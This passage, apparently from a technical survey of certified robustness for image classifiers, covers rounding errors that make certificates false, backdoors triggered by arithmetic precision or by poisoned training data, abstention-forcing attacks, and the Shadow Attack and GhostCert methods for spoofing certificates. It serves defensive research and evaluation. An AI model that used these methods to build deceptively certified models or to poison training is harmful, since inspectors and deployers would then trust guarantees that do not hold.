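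If inputs with different labels are always more than 2ε apart, accuracy and robustness don't conflict. A classifier could give each point the label of the nearest natural input. After an attacker moves an image by ε, the original is within ε and every natural input with another label is more than ε away, so the label stays correct. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, by Yang and colleagues, reports distances between images of different classes that support this assumption.

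Mangal and colleagues describe a 2023 result by Leino that extends this argument to certificates. For any data separated in this way, some function classifies every input correctly, is robust, and has Lipschitz certificates equal to the exact distance to the boundary. An efficient certifier can therefore be exact for a suitable function, even though it is loose for most networks.

The separability argument is more convincing for small budgets than for large ones. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, some attacked images no longer fit their labels, so perfect robust accuracy isn't a sensible target. At budgets where the labels stay the same, the example from Tsipras and colleagues gives no reason to think a loss of accuracy is unavoidable.

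### Why a suitable function can be hard to learn

The nearest-input rule uses the correct label of every natural image, but a developer has labels only for a training set. With only those images, the rule may mislabel a new photograph because the closest training image in pixel distance may show something else. The existence proof guarantees that a good function fits the whole distribution, but it doesn't provide a way to find that function from a sample.

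The network also needs enough capacity, and Mangal and colleagues note that a ReLU network needs more of it to approximate Leino's function than to represent a robust boundary alone. Such a network builds its scores from flat pieces. Two flat pieces can form a corner in the boundary, but the points at a fixed distance outside that corner lie on an arc, which takes many pieces to approximate. Even a large enough network may not learn the right weights.

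LipNeXt's results suggest that capacity and data explain part of the present loss. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, Hu and colleagues made the network four times as wide, which raised accuracy on unaltered images from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. On CIFAR-10, adding generated images raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 73.2% to 79.2% for a network of the same size. Earlier models had therefore not reached a fundamental limit, but nobody knows how far such gains can continue.

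### A stronger attack on a certified defence

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) tested how both figures change when the attacker tries harder. Its defence is against adversarial patches, where an attacker can replace everything inside one small square anywhere in the image. An attacker could do this by attaching a printed sticker to an object.

PatchCleanser works with any image classifier:

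1. Make 36 copies of the image, each with a mask over a different area. The masks overlap so that at least one of them hides the whole patch, wherever it is. For a 32 × 32 patch on a 224 × 224 image, each mask is 64 × 64.
2. Classify every copy. If all the labels agree, return that label.
3. Otherwise, take each copy whose label differs from the majority and add each of the 36 masks to it in turn. If its label never changes, return that label.
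4. If no copy passes this test, return the majority label.

The certificate requires the classifier to label the unaltered image correctly under every possible pair of masks. If an image meets this condition and an attacker adds a patch to it, one of the first masks hides the patch. The copy with that mask gets the correct label and keeps it whichever second mask is added. A copy with a wrong label can't pass step 3, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct label. The system therefore returns the correct label whatever the patch contains.

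Computing this certificate requires the unaltered image and its true label, so it gives a population guarantee rather than a per-input one. Certified accuracy on ImageNet was 62.1% for a patch covering 2% of the image. Accuracy on unaltered images was 83.9%, less than one percentage point below that of the same classifier without the defence. Certification therefore doesn't always greatly reduce accuracy on unaltered images, although this result is for patches and is weak evidence about ℓp budgets.

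In their case study, Xiang and colleagues attacked 1,000 test images from each dataset. The weaker attack tried one random patch location and took 100 optimisation steps, while the stronger one tried ten locations and took 200 steps. The stronger attack significantly lowered accuracy with and without PatchCleanser, but PatchCleanser's accuracy stayed above the certified figure. The proof rules out any patch within the size limit changing a certified prediction.

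The attacker optimised the patches against the undefended classifier, not against the masking procedure. An adaptive attack would probably lower PatchCleanser's accuracy further, so even the accuracy under the stronger attack is probably an overestimate. The certified figure may be too low, because a pair of masks can hide the object itself and make the certificate fail even if no patch would succeed. In a test on 5,000 images, using 36 small masks instead of four large ones raised certified accuracy from 44.3% to 62.2% but took about 8.5 times as long.

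### Which figure to use for which decision

A deployer who has to promise a minimum level of performance should use certified accuracy, after allowing for sampling error. Accuracy under attack can rule a model out. Leino and colleagues' network, for example, has 58.4% certified accuracy and 69.2% accuracy under PGD. It qualifies for an application that needs 55% accuracy against every attack within the budget, and fails for one that needs 75%. If the application needs 65%, the two figures don't show whether the network qualifies, and the deployer needs a tighter certifier or a stronger attack.

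When nobody requires a proof, accuracy under strong adaptive attacks is usually a better guide than certified accuracy to which of two models is more robust. At 8/255, De Palma and colleagues' PGD-trained network has a certified accuracy of zero under interval bounds, but it is probably more robust than the interval-trained one. Choosing by certified accuracy would favour the model that is easier to verify. Nandi and colleagues recommend comparing defences at the same accuracy on unaltered images, so that a gain in robustness doesn't hide a loss of accuracy on those images.

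If a system abstains whenever it lacks a certificate, the relevant figure is its certified accuracy at twice the attacker's budget, for the reason given earlier. Against an attacker limited to 36/255, such a system using LipNeXt is guaranteed to answer correctly on 68.6% of CIFAR-10 images, the certified accuracy at 72/255, rather than the 81.7% certified at 36/255.

If attacks are rare, accuracy on unaltered images may matter most. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model classifies 99.5% of them correctly, compared with LipNeXt's 92.7%. If the ordinary model failed on every attacked image and LipNeXt achieved only its certified 81.7% on them, the ordinary model would still be right more often unless attackers altered more than about 8% of inputs. That calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. For a login system, where one successful attack can do more harm than many mistaken refusals, the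 certified model could be the better choice at a much lower rate of attack.

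## The proved model and the program that runs

Most certifiers prove properties of a network that computes with real numbers. A deployed network computes with floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so it rounds the result of almost every operation. The two networks can label the same input differently, so a valid proof about the first may not hold for the second.

### Rounding and the order of operations

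A floating-point number is a binary version of scientific notation. The 64-bit format holds about 16 decimal digits and the 32-bit format about 7. In the 64-bit format, the next number after 2⁵³ is 2⁵³ + 2, so a computer that adds 1 to 2⁵³ has to round and can end up with 2⁵³ again. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use this example to show that the order of a sum can change its result:

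(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0

(2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1

The result of a floating-point calculation can depend on its precision. With real numbers, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1, but evaluating it from left to right gives 0 in the 32-bit format and 1 in the 64-bit format.

A neuron may add up thousands of products, and developers rarely control the order. This order can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of images the network handles at once. According to *TAO* (2025), the same system can produce slightly different numbers from one run to the next, and removing this variation slows the system and takes engineering effort.

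Rounding can also break a property that a proof relies on. In exact arithmetic, the output of the SoftSign function never falls as its input rises. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that the output of the 32-bit version can fall.

Rounding can therefore cause a false certificate in two ways. Errors in the certifier's arithmetic can make the certified radius too large, and errors in the network's arithmetic can change the label.

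### False certificates from rounding

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, the complete certifier that Tjeng and colleagues built. Complete certifiers are easy targets because they approve predictions right up to the true limit, which leaves no slack to absorb rounding errors. The attack had three steps:

1. Darken a test image until the certifier only just approves it.
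2. Use the certifier to find the alteration within the budget that brings the margin closest to zero.
3. Make tiny random changes to the altered image, without exceeding the budget, until rounding pushes the margin below zero.

Jia and Rinard searched for adversarial examples that a certifier had ruled out, using 32 MNIST and 32 CIFAR-10 images and five programs that carry out the same network calculations in different ways. They succeeded in 82 of the 320 combinations of image and program. A fast but less precise program accounted for 32 of the 82.

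False certificates were harder to obtain from CROWN, an incomplete certifier. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, because its looser bounds left a margin for error. Jia and Rinard could produce false certificates with CROWN only by designing the network as well as the input.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attacked unmodified test images. They looked for adversarial examples at almost exactly the certified radius, where a tiny overestimate of the radius is enough to make the certificate false. Measuring the size of an alteration also involves rounding, so they used two threat models. In the weak one, the size calculated by ordinary software must be within the radius. In the strong one, a guaranteed upper limit on the true size must be within the radius.

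| Model | Success rate, weak threat model | Success rate, strong threat model |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | About 50% | About 5% |
| Linear classifiers trained on MNIST | Up to 23.2% | Up to 0.16% |
| Network with one hidden neuron, certified with β-CROWN | 2.6% | Not tested |
| Ordinary network with 100 hidden neurons, certified with an exact solver | 15.8% | Not tested |
| Randomised smoothing on MNIST | Up to 21.1% | Not tested |

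The strong threat model gives better evidence of false certificates, because an alteration that succeeds in the weak one may actually lie just outside the certified region. Under the strong model, failures on trained linear classifiers were rare, and the results for neural networks are less conclusive.

Jin and colleagues show that subtracting a small safety margin from every radius isn't sound, because the rounding error depends on the model and the data. They could construct linear classifiers with adversarial examples within the reduced radius even when the margin was 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic instead, in which the certifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, then reports the lowest possible radius. This cut the attack's success rate on random linear classifiers to zero in both threat models.

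In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) identify a further problem with randomised smoothing. The smoothing proof requires the clouds of noisy copies around two nearby images to overlap, but floating-point rounding leaves traces of a pixel's original brightness in the last digits of its noisy value. Across thousands of pixels, these traces can make the two clouds almost completely separate, so a specially built base classifier can tell the images apart. In a one-pixel example, smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 although an input about 0.8 away had a different label.

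Voráček and Hein built a classifier for 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which they sorted into two classes. Smoothing gave it a certified accuracy of 100% at an ℓ2 radius of 3, yet every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They warn that a dishonest company could combine such a classifier with an ordinary network to pass an inspection that uses a known test set.

They also developed a sound version of smoothing. It is almost as fast as the unsound original for images with a fixed set of brightness levels, and it gave nearly the same certificates on the ordinary classifiers they tested, so operators lose little by switching to it.

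### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász and colleagues distinguish two kinds of soundness. A certifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the output of the real-number network, even though the certifier uses floating-point arithmetic. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed network can produce. They prove that a theoretically sound certifier need not be practically sound.

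A certifier's bounds can exclude the deployed network's output if the two add numbers in different orders, as the earlier sum shows. Suppose a certifier uses interval arithmetic to calculate (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1. Nothing needs rounding, so both bounds are 1, which is correct for real numbers. But a deployed network that calculates (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ outputs 0, because it rounds 2⁵³ + 1 to 2⁵³. If the certifier had used the network's order, it would have rounded 2⁵³ + 1 down to 2⁵³ and up to 2⁵³ + 2, giving final bounds of 0 and 2, which contain both answers.

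Interval bounds are practically sound if the network always adds numbers in one known order and the certifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules. If the network may use any order, a certifier that picks the wrong one can miss a possible output. The same is true of linear relaxations, because they reduce to interval arithmetic when the calculation is a plain sum. Exact arithmetic in the certifier doesn't help, because it only gives more accurate bounds for the real-number network. Adding the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always work either, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

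They also built MNIST networks with backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger activates. The trigger was the deployment environment, whereas it is usually a pattern in the input. A few added neurons calculated a sum that depended on the precision or order of the arithmetic, and certain results made the network return wrong labels. One network was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, on a graphics processor, was 98.11% accurate when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% when it processed one.

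Szász and colleagues ran eight certifiers, in ten configurations, on these networks. A practically sound certifier would have approved none of the predictions, because each network could return wrong labels in some environment. All ten configurations missed the backdoors that depended on precision. Of the three backdoors that depended on order, all ten detected the easiest, six missed the second and all ten missed the hardest.

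The hardest backdoor never activated in the eight environments the researchers tried, so it is weaker evidence of a practical danger. The precision backdoors did activate, but an operator could guard against them with a certifier that models the deployed network's precision.

### Accidental errors and deliberately built models

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how much more harm a malicious developer can cause than would arise by chance. Murray first examined three 32-bit networks with ordinary trained weights and found false certificates only at ℓ2 radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual radii for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3, a PGD search found no false certificate for any test image.

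Murray then changed the weights so that the networks added and subtracted large numbers, which cancel out almost perfectly in real arithmetic but leave rounding errors. The MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and a certifier that assumes real arithmetic approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of those images, Murray found an adversarial example inside the radius. At least 370 of the certificates issued for the equivalent CIFAR-10 network, or 7.9%, were false.

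False certificates are a small risk for a developer who trains a network, runs it in 32-bit arithmetic and certifies it at ordinary radii with an incomplete certifier. An attacker would need an original image almost exactly at the limit of what the certifier approves. The risk is higher with a complete certifier, which leaves no slack, or with 16-bit arithmetic, where Murray found false certificates at radii of up to about 0.009.

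Relying on a certificate is much riskier when the network is someone else's, because the supplier can choose weights that make the certificate false. This risk applies to companies that download models and regulators who inspect them.

### Integer and fixed-point networks

Adding integers gives the same result in any order, as long as the total isn't too large to store. A network that uses only integers therefore avoids floating-point errors.

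Jia and Rinard describe a related method that keeps floating-point hardware but restricts the numbers. If every product is a multiple of some step, and the total rounding error is less than half a step, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact answer. For example, with a step of 0.01 and an error of at most 0.001, if the computed value is 3.1404, the exact answer must be 3.14. Binarised networks restrict the numbers further, to two values, and sound and complete certifiers exist for them.

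Fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point, also makes practically sound certification possible because it limits rounding error. But all these methods require a network that works with coarse numbers, and Jia and Rinard noted in 2020 that researchers had done much less work on making such networks robust. Voráček and Hein add that an integer-only version of randomised smoothing doesn't support some modern designs, including transformers. Its certificates are also approximate, because it derives them from continuous noise.

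### A formally verified certifier

Programming mistakes can also make a certifier wrong. To address this, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, wrote a Lipschitz certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check proofs that code meets its specification. The certifier calculates with exact fractions, so its own arithmetic has no hidden rounding errors.

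The project exposed three flaws in the earlier code of Leino and colleagues:

- For a network with extremely small weights, rounding produced a Lipschitz bound of zero. This would mean that the scores never change, so the program certified every prediction at every radius.
- A small constant that prevented division by zero could make the Lipschitz bound far too low. On one MNIST network, the program reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, but Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.
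- The program certified any prediction for which all the scores were equal, although a tie means that the input is on a decision boundary.

Only the first flaw comes from floating-point arithmetic. The other two are coding errors, which nobody could find by checking the mathematical proof alone.

The power method, which Leino and colleagues used to estimate how much a layer can stretch its input, has a more basic problem. It approaches the answer from below, so stopping early gives a Lipschitz bound that is too small. Tobler and colleagues replaced it with Gram iteration, which approaches from above. Starting with the layer's matrix M, it repeatedly multiplies the current matrix by its own transpose. After n rounds, the result Mₙ gives the bound

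‖M‖ ≤ (‖Mₙ‖_F)^(1/2ⁿ)

where ‖Mₙ‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If a layer doubles one coordinate and leaves another unchanged, the true answer is 2. The bound is 2.236 at the start, 2.031 after one round and 2.001 after two.

Calculating the Lipschitz bounds took 17 minutes for an MNIST network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network. After that, each certificate took about 8 milliseconds. Certified accuracy was 95.40% on MNIST at a radius of 0.3 and 35.95% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.141. These results were within 0.01 and 0.22 percentage points, respectively, of those from the unverified code.

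The verified certifier supports only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, which partly explains the low CIFAR-10 figure. Tobler and colleagues acknowledge that its specification describes a network that uses real arithmetic. Murray's false certificates all came from this method, so even a formally verified certifier can be wrong about the deployed network.

### Lipschitz certificates that allow for rounding

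Using a larger Lipschitz constant can't solve this problem. Rounding can move a network's output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the floating-point network has no Lipschitz constant at all. Murray instead keeps the constant L for the real-number margin and subtracts two limits on the rounding error:

margin at x − L·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

E₁ limits the error at x, where the certifier takes the margin from the floating-point network. E₂ limits the error at every other input in the ball. If the margin is 0.50, L·ε is 0.45, E₁ is 0.01 and E₂ is 0.02, the prediction passes by 0.02. If E₁ and E₂ are both 0.03, it fails, although a certifier that assumed real arithmetic would approve it.

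The error limits hold whatever the order in which a neuron adds its products, which addresses part of the objection from Szász and colleagues. The certifier also checks that no number in the network can grow too large for the format.

The table shows how much Murray's method reduces certified accuracy. In the version with measurements, the developer also runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic to measure the rounding errors. Murray intends this version for evaluation before deployment.

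| Dataset and ℓ2 radius | Assuming real arithmetic | Allowing for rounding | Allowing for rounding, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing), 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because the images contain more pixel values, which makes the bounds on rounding error larger, and because the certified radius is smaller. The size of the network isn't the cause, since a network of the same design for handwritten characters lost less than one percentage point.

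Murray calculated the CIFAR-10 network's Lipschitz bounds in about 20 seconds on a laptop, and certifying an image took 2 to 16 milliseconds. The certifier rejected every false certificate Murray had found, and it approved nothing on the maliciously altered networks at the usual radii.

The certifier approves nothing in 16-bit arithmetic and currently supports only fully connected ReLU networks. The theory doesn't cover specialised hardware or operations that a processor merges to save time. Proof-checking software has confirmed the theory, but the certifier is an unverified Python program.

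Developers often convert a network into another format before certifying it, which can change its behaviour. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses this wider problem by using one definition of the network both to run it and to prove properties of it, with explicit rules for 32-bit arithmetic. However, the fast code that runs on graphics processors is still unverified.

### Testing the deployed system

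An attack on the deployed system doesn't have this gap, because it measures the program's own outputs, including any rounding errors. But testers need the same hardware, software, precision and batch size as the live system, and they should repeat the test when any of these change. A test that processed ten images at a time, for example, would have missed the backdoor that activated for single images.

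A simple accuracy test in the right environment would reveal a network that gets 99.89% of its answers wrong. Murray's altered MNIST network would pass such a test with 98.33% accuracy, so a deployer would also need to search for adversarial examples or use a certifier that accounts for rounding.

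## Attacks on systems that rely on certificates

An attacker can harm a certified system without making any certificate false. They can make the certifier reject correct predictions, so the system stops answering. They can alter an input beyond the budget and obtain a valid certificate for a wrong label. They can also use the certified radii to find smaller alterations that change the prediction.

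### Forcing abstention within the budget

An attacker can make a certified system withhold a correct prediction if the original input lies between ε and 2ε from the decision boundary. Leino and colleagues call this a degradation attack and show in experiments that it works against leading certified defences.

The attacker only needs to alter inputs within the perturbation budget and does not need to influence training. Knowing the model's gradients helps because they indicate the direction of the decision boundary.

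A developer can calculate in advance the most a degradation attack could achieve against a Lipschitz network by subtracting certified accuracy at 2ε from certified accuracy at ε. For LipNeXt on CIFAR-10, an attacker limited to an ℓ2 budget of 36/255 can make the system withhold correct answers on at most 81.7% − 68.6% = 13.1% of images.

The direct remedy for a degradation attack is to train the model for twice the expected perturbation budget, which usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The attack never produces a wrong answer, so the harm depends on what the system does when it abstains.

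### Backdoors that make certification fail

Lorenz and colleagues studied an attacker who tampers with the model before deployment so that a trigger later makes certification fail. Their trigger was the small white square mentioned earlier, but in practice it could be a sticker on a road sign or a few lines of code in an app.

An attacker who supplies the finished model has full control over its training. They train it to be accurate and certifiable on ordinary images, and add a third term for images with the trigger:

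max( 0, smallest value of [ lower bound on correct label's score − upper bound on rival's score ] )

The term is the lower bound for the correct label minus the highest upper bound for any rival label. If these bounds are 2.0 and 1.4, the term is 0.6 and the certifier approves the prediction. Training pushes the term down to zero, where the certifier can no longer separate the two labels.

An attacker who can only contribute training data adds images with the trigger and random labels. The network can't learn a consistent label for these images, so its class scores for a triggered image are close together and the certifier usually fails to certify the prediction.

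The table shows the share of predictions on attacked networks that the certifier approved. "Poisoned" means the attacker added triggered images equal to 1% of the training set.

| Task and ℓ∞ budget | Training and attack | Ordinary images | Images with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.02 | Ordinary training, poisoned | 86.6% | 15.6% |
| MNIST, 0.02 | Certified training, poisoned | 97.2% | 33.8% |
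| MNIST, 0.05 | Attacker controls training | 94.1% | 0.0% |
| Traffic signs, 0.01 | Certified training, poisoned | 73.5% | 32.2% |

The paper's abstract attributes a fall of up to 95 percentage points to 1% poisoning, but that figure comes from the third row, where the attacker controlled training and also taught the network to label triggered images correctly. The largest fall from 1% poisoning was about 85 points, from 88.3% to 3.5%, in a separate series of runs on MNIST. With 0.5% poisoning, the certified share still fell to 8.9%.

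A developer who tests on ordinary images will see little sign of the poisoning. It lowered the share of these images that were certified by at most 6 percentage points on MNIST and 8 on traffic signs, and it lowered accuracy by about a point or less.

Lorenz and colleagues tried three existing defences against backdoors. One removes neurons that are inactive on clean data. Removing 75% of the neurons in one layer raised the certified share of triggered digits from 15.6% to 38.0%, compared with 90.8% for ordinary digits. The other two check whether a trigger pushes images towards a particular label, so they missed this backdoor, which has no target label.

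The experiments mostly used small networks, since the certifiers work poorly on large ones. On a network with six convolutional layers, the trigger cut the certified share from 50% to 32% at a budget of 0.003. Lorenz and colleagues expect similar backdoors to work against randomised smoothing but did not test this.

An operator who certifies each input at run time will at least see the abstention rate jump, but certifying only before deployment gives no such warning. The poisoned network in the first row classified just 29.3% of triggered digits correctly, and without a run-time check the system would return all the wrong labels.

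### How much work the fallback must handle

Every forced abstention sends an input to the fallback. If the model always runs first, the average cost per input is

cost of the model + a × (cost of the fallback)

where a is the share of inputs on which the model abstains. Lorenz and colleagues estimate that a person takes about a thousand times as long as a model to classify an input, so a small rise in a can overwhelm a team of reviewers.

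Suppose an app store receives 10,000 apps a day, and its malware detector abstains on 3% of ordinary apps and 66% of apps with a trigger. Reviewers check the apps it abstains on, which is 300 on a normal day. If an attacker hides the trigger in a software library that a fifth of the apps use, reviewers have to check 240 ordinary apps and 1,320 triggered ones. A team that can check 400 a day falls behind by another 1,160 apps every day, which delays honest developers' apps too.

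An attacker can also force a system to fall back on more computation. The proxy certificate described earlier averages 829 passes per image when it falls back on full smoothing for about 40% of images. An attacker who made the proxy reject every image would raise the average to about 2,000 passes.

Lorenz and colleagues conclude that the fallback must be able to handle the system's full load. This is sound advice for a car, where the fallback is to stop safely or hand control to a driver who is already there. It is much harder to follow when the fallback is human review, because a company that could afford to review every input by hand would have little need for the model.

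A smaller fallback is reasonable if the deployer can justify a limit on forced abstentions. LipNeXt at 36/255 abstains on at most 18.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and at most 31.4% under any attack within the budget, so a fallback that can handle a third of the load would be enough on average. But this limit doesn't cover backdoor triggers that exceed the budget, or attackers who submit large numbers of ambiguous images. A deployer who faces either threat needs to provide full capacity or decide which inputs can wait. The app store could limit how many uncertified apps each developer can have in the queue, so that one attacker can't block everyone else.

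Using a second certified model as the fallback looks like a cheap way to reduce abstentions, but it can break the guarantee. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, examine systems that combine certified models in this way. Suppose ε is 0.5 and the system returns the first model's label if it has a certificate, and otherwise the second model's:

1. The first model wrongly labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon". The photograph is only 0.3 from that model's boundary, so it gets no certificate.
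2. The second model labels the photograph "panda" with a certificate, and the system returns "panda".
3. An attacker moves the photograph 0.4 further from the first model's boundary. It is now 0.7 away, so the first model certifies "gibbon" and the system returns that label.

The system's answer changed even though the alteration was within the budget and both certificates were valid, because each certificate covers only its own model. A deployer who chains certified models needs a proof for the combined system, including the rule that chooses between them.

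### Shadow Attack

An attacker who exceeds the budget can make the system abstain or, worse, issue a valid certificate for a wrong label. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) introduced Shadow Attack, which produces these spoofed certificates. In the paper's opening example, an unaltered ImageNet photograph had a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.13. The altered version got a wrong label with a radius of 0.24, so an operator who treated the radius as a measure of confidence would trust the altered photograph more.

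To obtain a large radius, Shadow Attack has to carry the image well into the region of the wrong label while keeping it natural to look at. It assumes full knowledge of the model and minimises

(error on the wrong label, averaged over noisy copies) + λ₁C + λ₂T + λ₃D

The first term makes the network return the attacker's label on as many noisy copies as possible, which produces a large certified radius under randomised smoothing. The other terms keep the alteration inconspicuous. C penalises large average changes in each colour channel, T penalises differences between neighbouring pixels' changes, and D penalises differences between the changes to red, green and blue. This usually produces a smooth pattern of lighter and darker areas, like a shadow, which people tend to overlook even if its ℓ2 size is large.

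For CIFAR-10, Ghiasi and colleagues tried every wrong label for each image and kept the best result. For ImageNet, they tried only ten per image to save computation. The attack found a wrong label for every image on which the smoothed classifier had originally given an answer. A restricted version that changes all three colour channels equally succeeded on 98.5% of those images.

| Dataset | Noise σ | Average radius, natural images | Average radius, attacked images |
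|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the spoofed radii were larger than the natural ones at every noise level. On ImageNet, they were almost 40% smaller than the natural ones at the two higher noise levels, although trying more wrong labels would probably have increased the spoofed radii.

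These results undermine Liu and colleagues' proposal to reject inputs with small certified radii, which assumes that correctly classified inputs have larger ones. On CIFAR-10 with σ at 0.12, images altered by Shadow Attack generally had larger certified radii than natural ones. The spoofed radii clustered tightly around 0.22, so a threshold of 0.20 would accept nearly all the attacked images and reject most of the natural ones.

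The attack also works on networks certified with bounds instead of noise. Ghiasi and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP, which combines interval bounds with linear relaxations. Against these networks, the attacker minimises the worst-case error that the certifier computes for the wrong label.

At an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, the larger networks certified a wrong label for an average of 50% of attacked images, while correctly classifying and certifying only 46% of natural images. At 8/255, the figures were 33% and 29%. The paper's text gives the attack's success rate at 2/255 as roughly 15%, which doesn't match its table of results.

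### GhostCert

Shadow Attack makes large changes to images. On two ImageNet photographs, it needed ℓ2 alterations of about 13, equivalent to changing every number in a 224 × 224 colour image by almost nine brightness steps. In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, Vo, Haq and colleagues presented GhostCert, an attack designed to spoof certificates with smaller changes. It obtained equal or larger certified radii on the same two photographs with alterations of 4 and 6.

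| Photograph | Radius before attack | Shadow Attack: size of change | Shadow Attack: spoofed radius | GhostCert: size of change | GhostCert: spoofed radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | 13.28 | 1.14 | 4 | 1.23 |
| Second | 0.58 | 12.94 | 1.23 | 6 | 1.23 |

GhostCert saves distance by altering only the parts of the image that matter most to the classifier:

1. Compute a map of which pixels most influence the prediction.
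2. Use Segment Anything, a model that finds the outlines of objects, to divide the image into regions.
3. Select the regions that overlap most with the influential pixels.
4. Run PGD on noisy copies of the image, changing only the selected regions and keeping the total ℓ2 change within a limit.

Because the regions follow the edges of real objects, the changes are harder to notice than a patch with an arbitrary outline.

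Vo and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the model and its noise level. For each setting, they attacked 100 ImageNet photographs that the defended model had classified correctly, limiting the ℓ2 size of the perturbation to 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a label chosen in advance.

| Defence | Attack | GhostCert success rate | Shadow Attack success rate |
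|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing with three ResNet-50 networks, σ = 0.25 | Untargeted | About 100% | About 40% |
| Smoothing with three ResNet-50 networks, σ = 0.25 | Targeted | Over 80% | Just over 20% |
| DensePure (a diffusion denoiser and a large transformer) | Untargeted | 30% to 100%, depending on the settings | 30% to 65% |

GhostCert also succeeded more often than Shadow Attack against smoothing with a single ResNet-50, at all three noise levels. More noise made targeted attacks on the three-network defence less successful. Vo and colleagues judge DensePure the strongest of the defences they tested, though GhostCert could still defeat it.

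A successful attack in these tests may have only a small certified radius. A deployer who requires a minimum radius would reject some of the attacked images, so the success rates overstate the danger to such a system. But the spoofed radii against the single network were often at least as large as those of the original photographs.

The evidence that people can't see the changes is limited too. Vo and colleagues showed online workers pairs of attacked images, one made with GhostCert and one with Shadow Attack, and asked which looked more natural. The workers chose the GhostCert image 58% to 74% of the time, but they weren't asked to tell attacked images from untouched ones.

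Spoofing attempts that fail can still prevent the system from returning a label. In targeted attacks on the single network with σ at 0.5 and an ℓ2 limit of 2, the system abstained on 84% of the photographs because the changes had moved them close to a boundary but not far enough past it. Counting these abstentions as failed attacks would make the defence look stronger than it is. *Robust Privacy* avoids this problem in its tests of attacks on private data by making the model always return a label.

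### Why the theorem survives

A certificate for a received image z covers the original x only if x lies within the certified radius. For the first photograph in the comparison, GhostCert moved the image by 4 and the spoofed radius was 1.23, so the certificate does not cover the original. Apart from a small chance of sampling error, the network does give the same wrong label to every image within 1.23 of z.

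The theorem even sets a minimum price for spoofing. The original has a certified ball of one label around it and the attacked image has a certified ball of another. The two can't overlap, since any image in both would need two labels. If R(x) and R(z) are the two radii, then

‖z − x‖ ≥ R(x) + R(z)

For the first photograph, the attacker had to move at least 0.40 + 1.23 = 1.63.

Requiring a larger certified radius therefore increases the smallest change an attacker must make, but it can backfire. If the operator of that system required a radius of 0.5, it would reject the original photograph, whose radius is 0.40, and accept the attacked one. A large radius is evidence that a prediction is stable, and an operator who treats it as evidence that the prediction is correct gives the attacker a reason to produce inputs with large radii. A later section discusses whether real attackers would keep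 to the certified budget.

### Using certificates to find smaller alterations

An attacker can use a certificate to narrow the search for an adversarial example. If an image has a certified radius of 0.6, no alteration smaller than that can change the model's prediction, so the attacker only needs to try larger ones. Cullen and colleagues used this idea to build the Certification Aware Attack.

The attacker first moves the image in the direction that most quickly narrows the gap between the two leading labels. Each step is slightly longer than the certified radius at the current point, within preset limits. Once the label changes, the attacker moves the image back towards the original to make the alteration smaller. The attacker uses the certificate here too, because any step shorter than the certified radius of the adversarial example keeps the wrong label.

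Suppose the boundary is a distance of 1 away, the certifier can prove 60% of the true distance at any point, each step is 5% longer than the certified radius, and the minimum step is 0.1:

| Step | Distance from the original | Certified radius there | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.60 | Correct |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.22 | Correct |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.08 | Correct |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.02 | Correct |
| 4 | 1.06 | 0.04 | Wrong |
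| 5, moving back | 1.03 | 0.02 | Wrong |

After five steps, the alteration is only 3% larger than the smallest possible. An attacker who used fixed steps of 0.1 would need about twice as many to cross the boundary.

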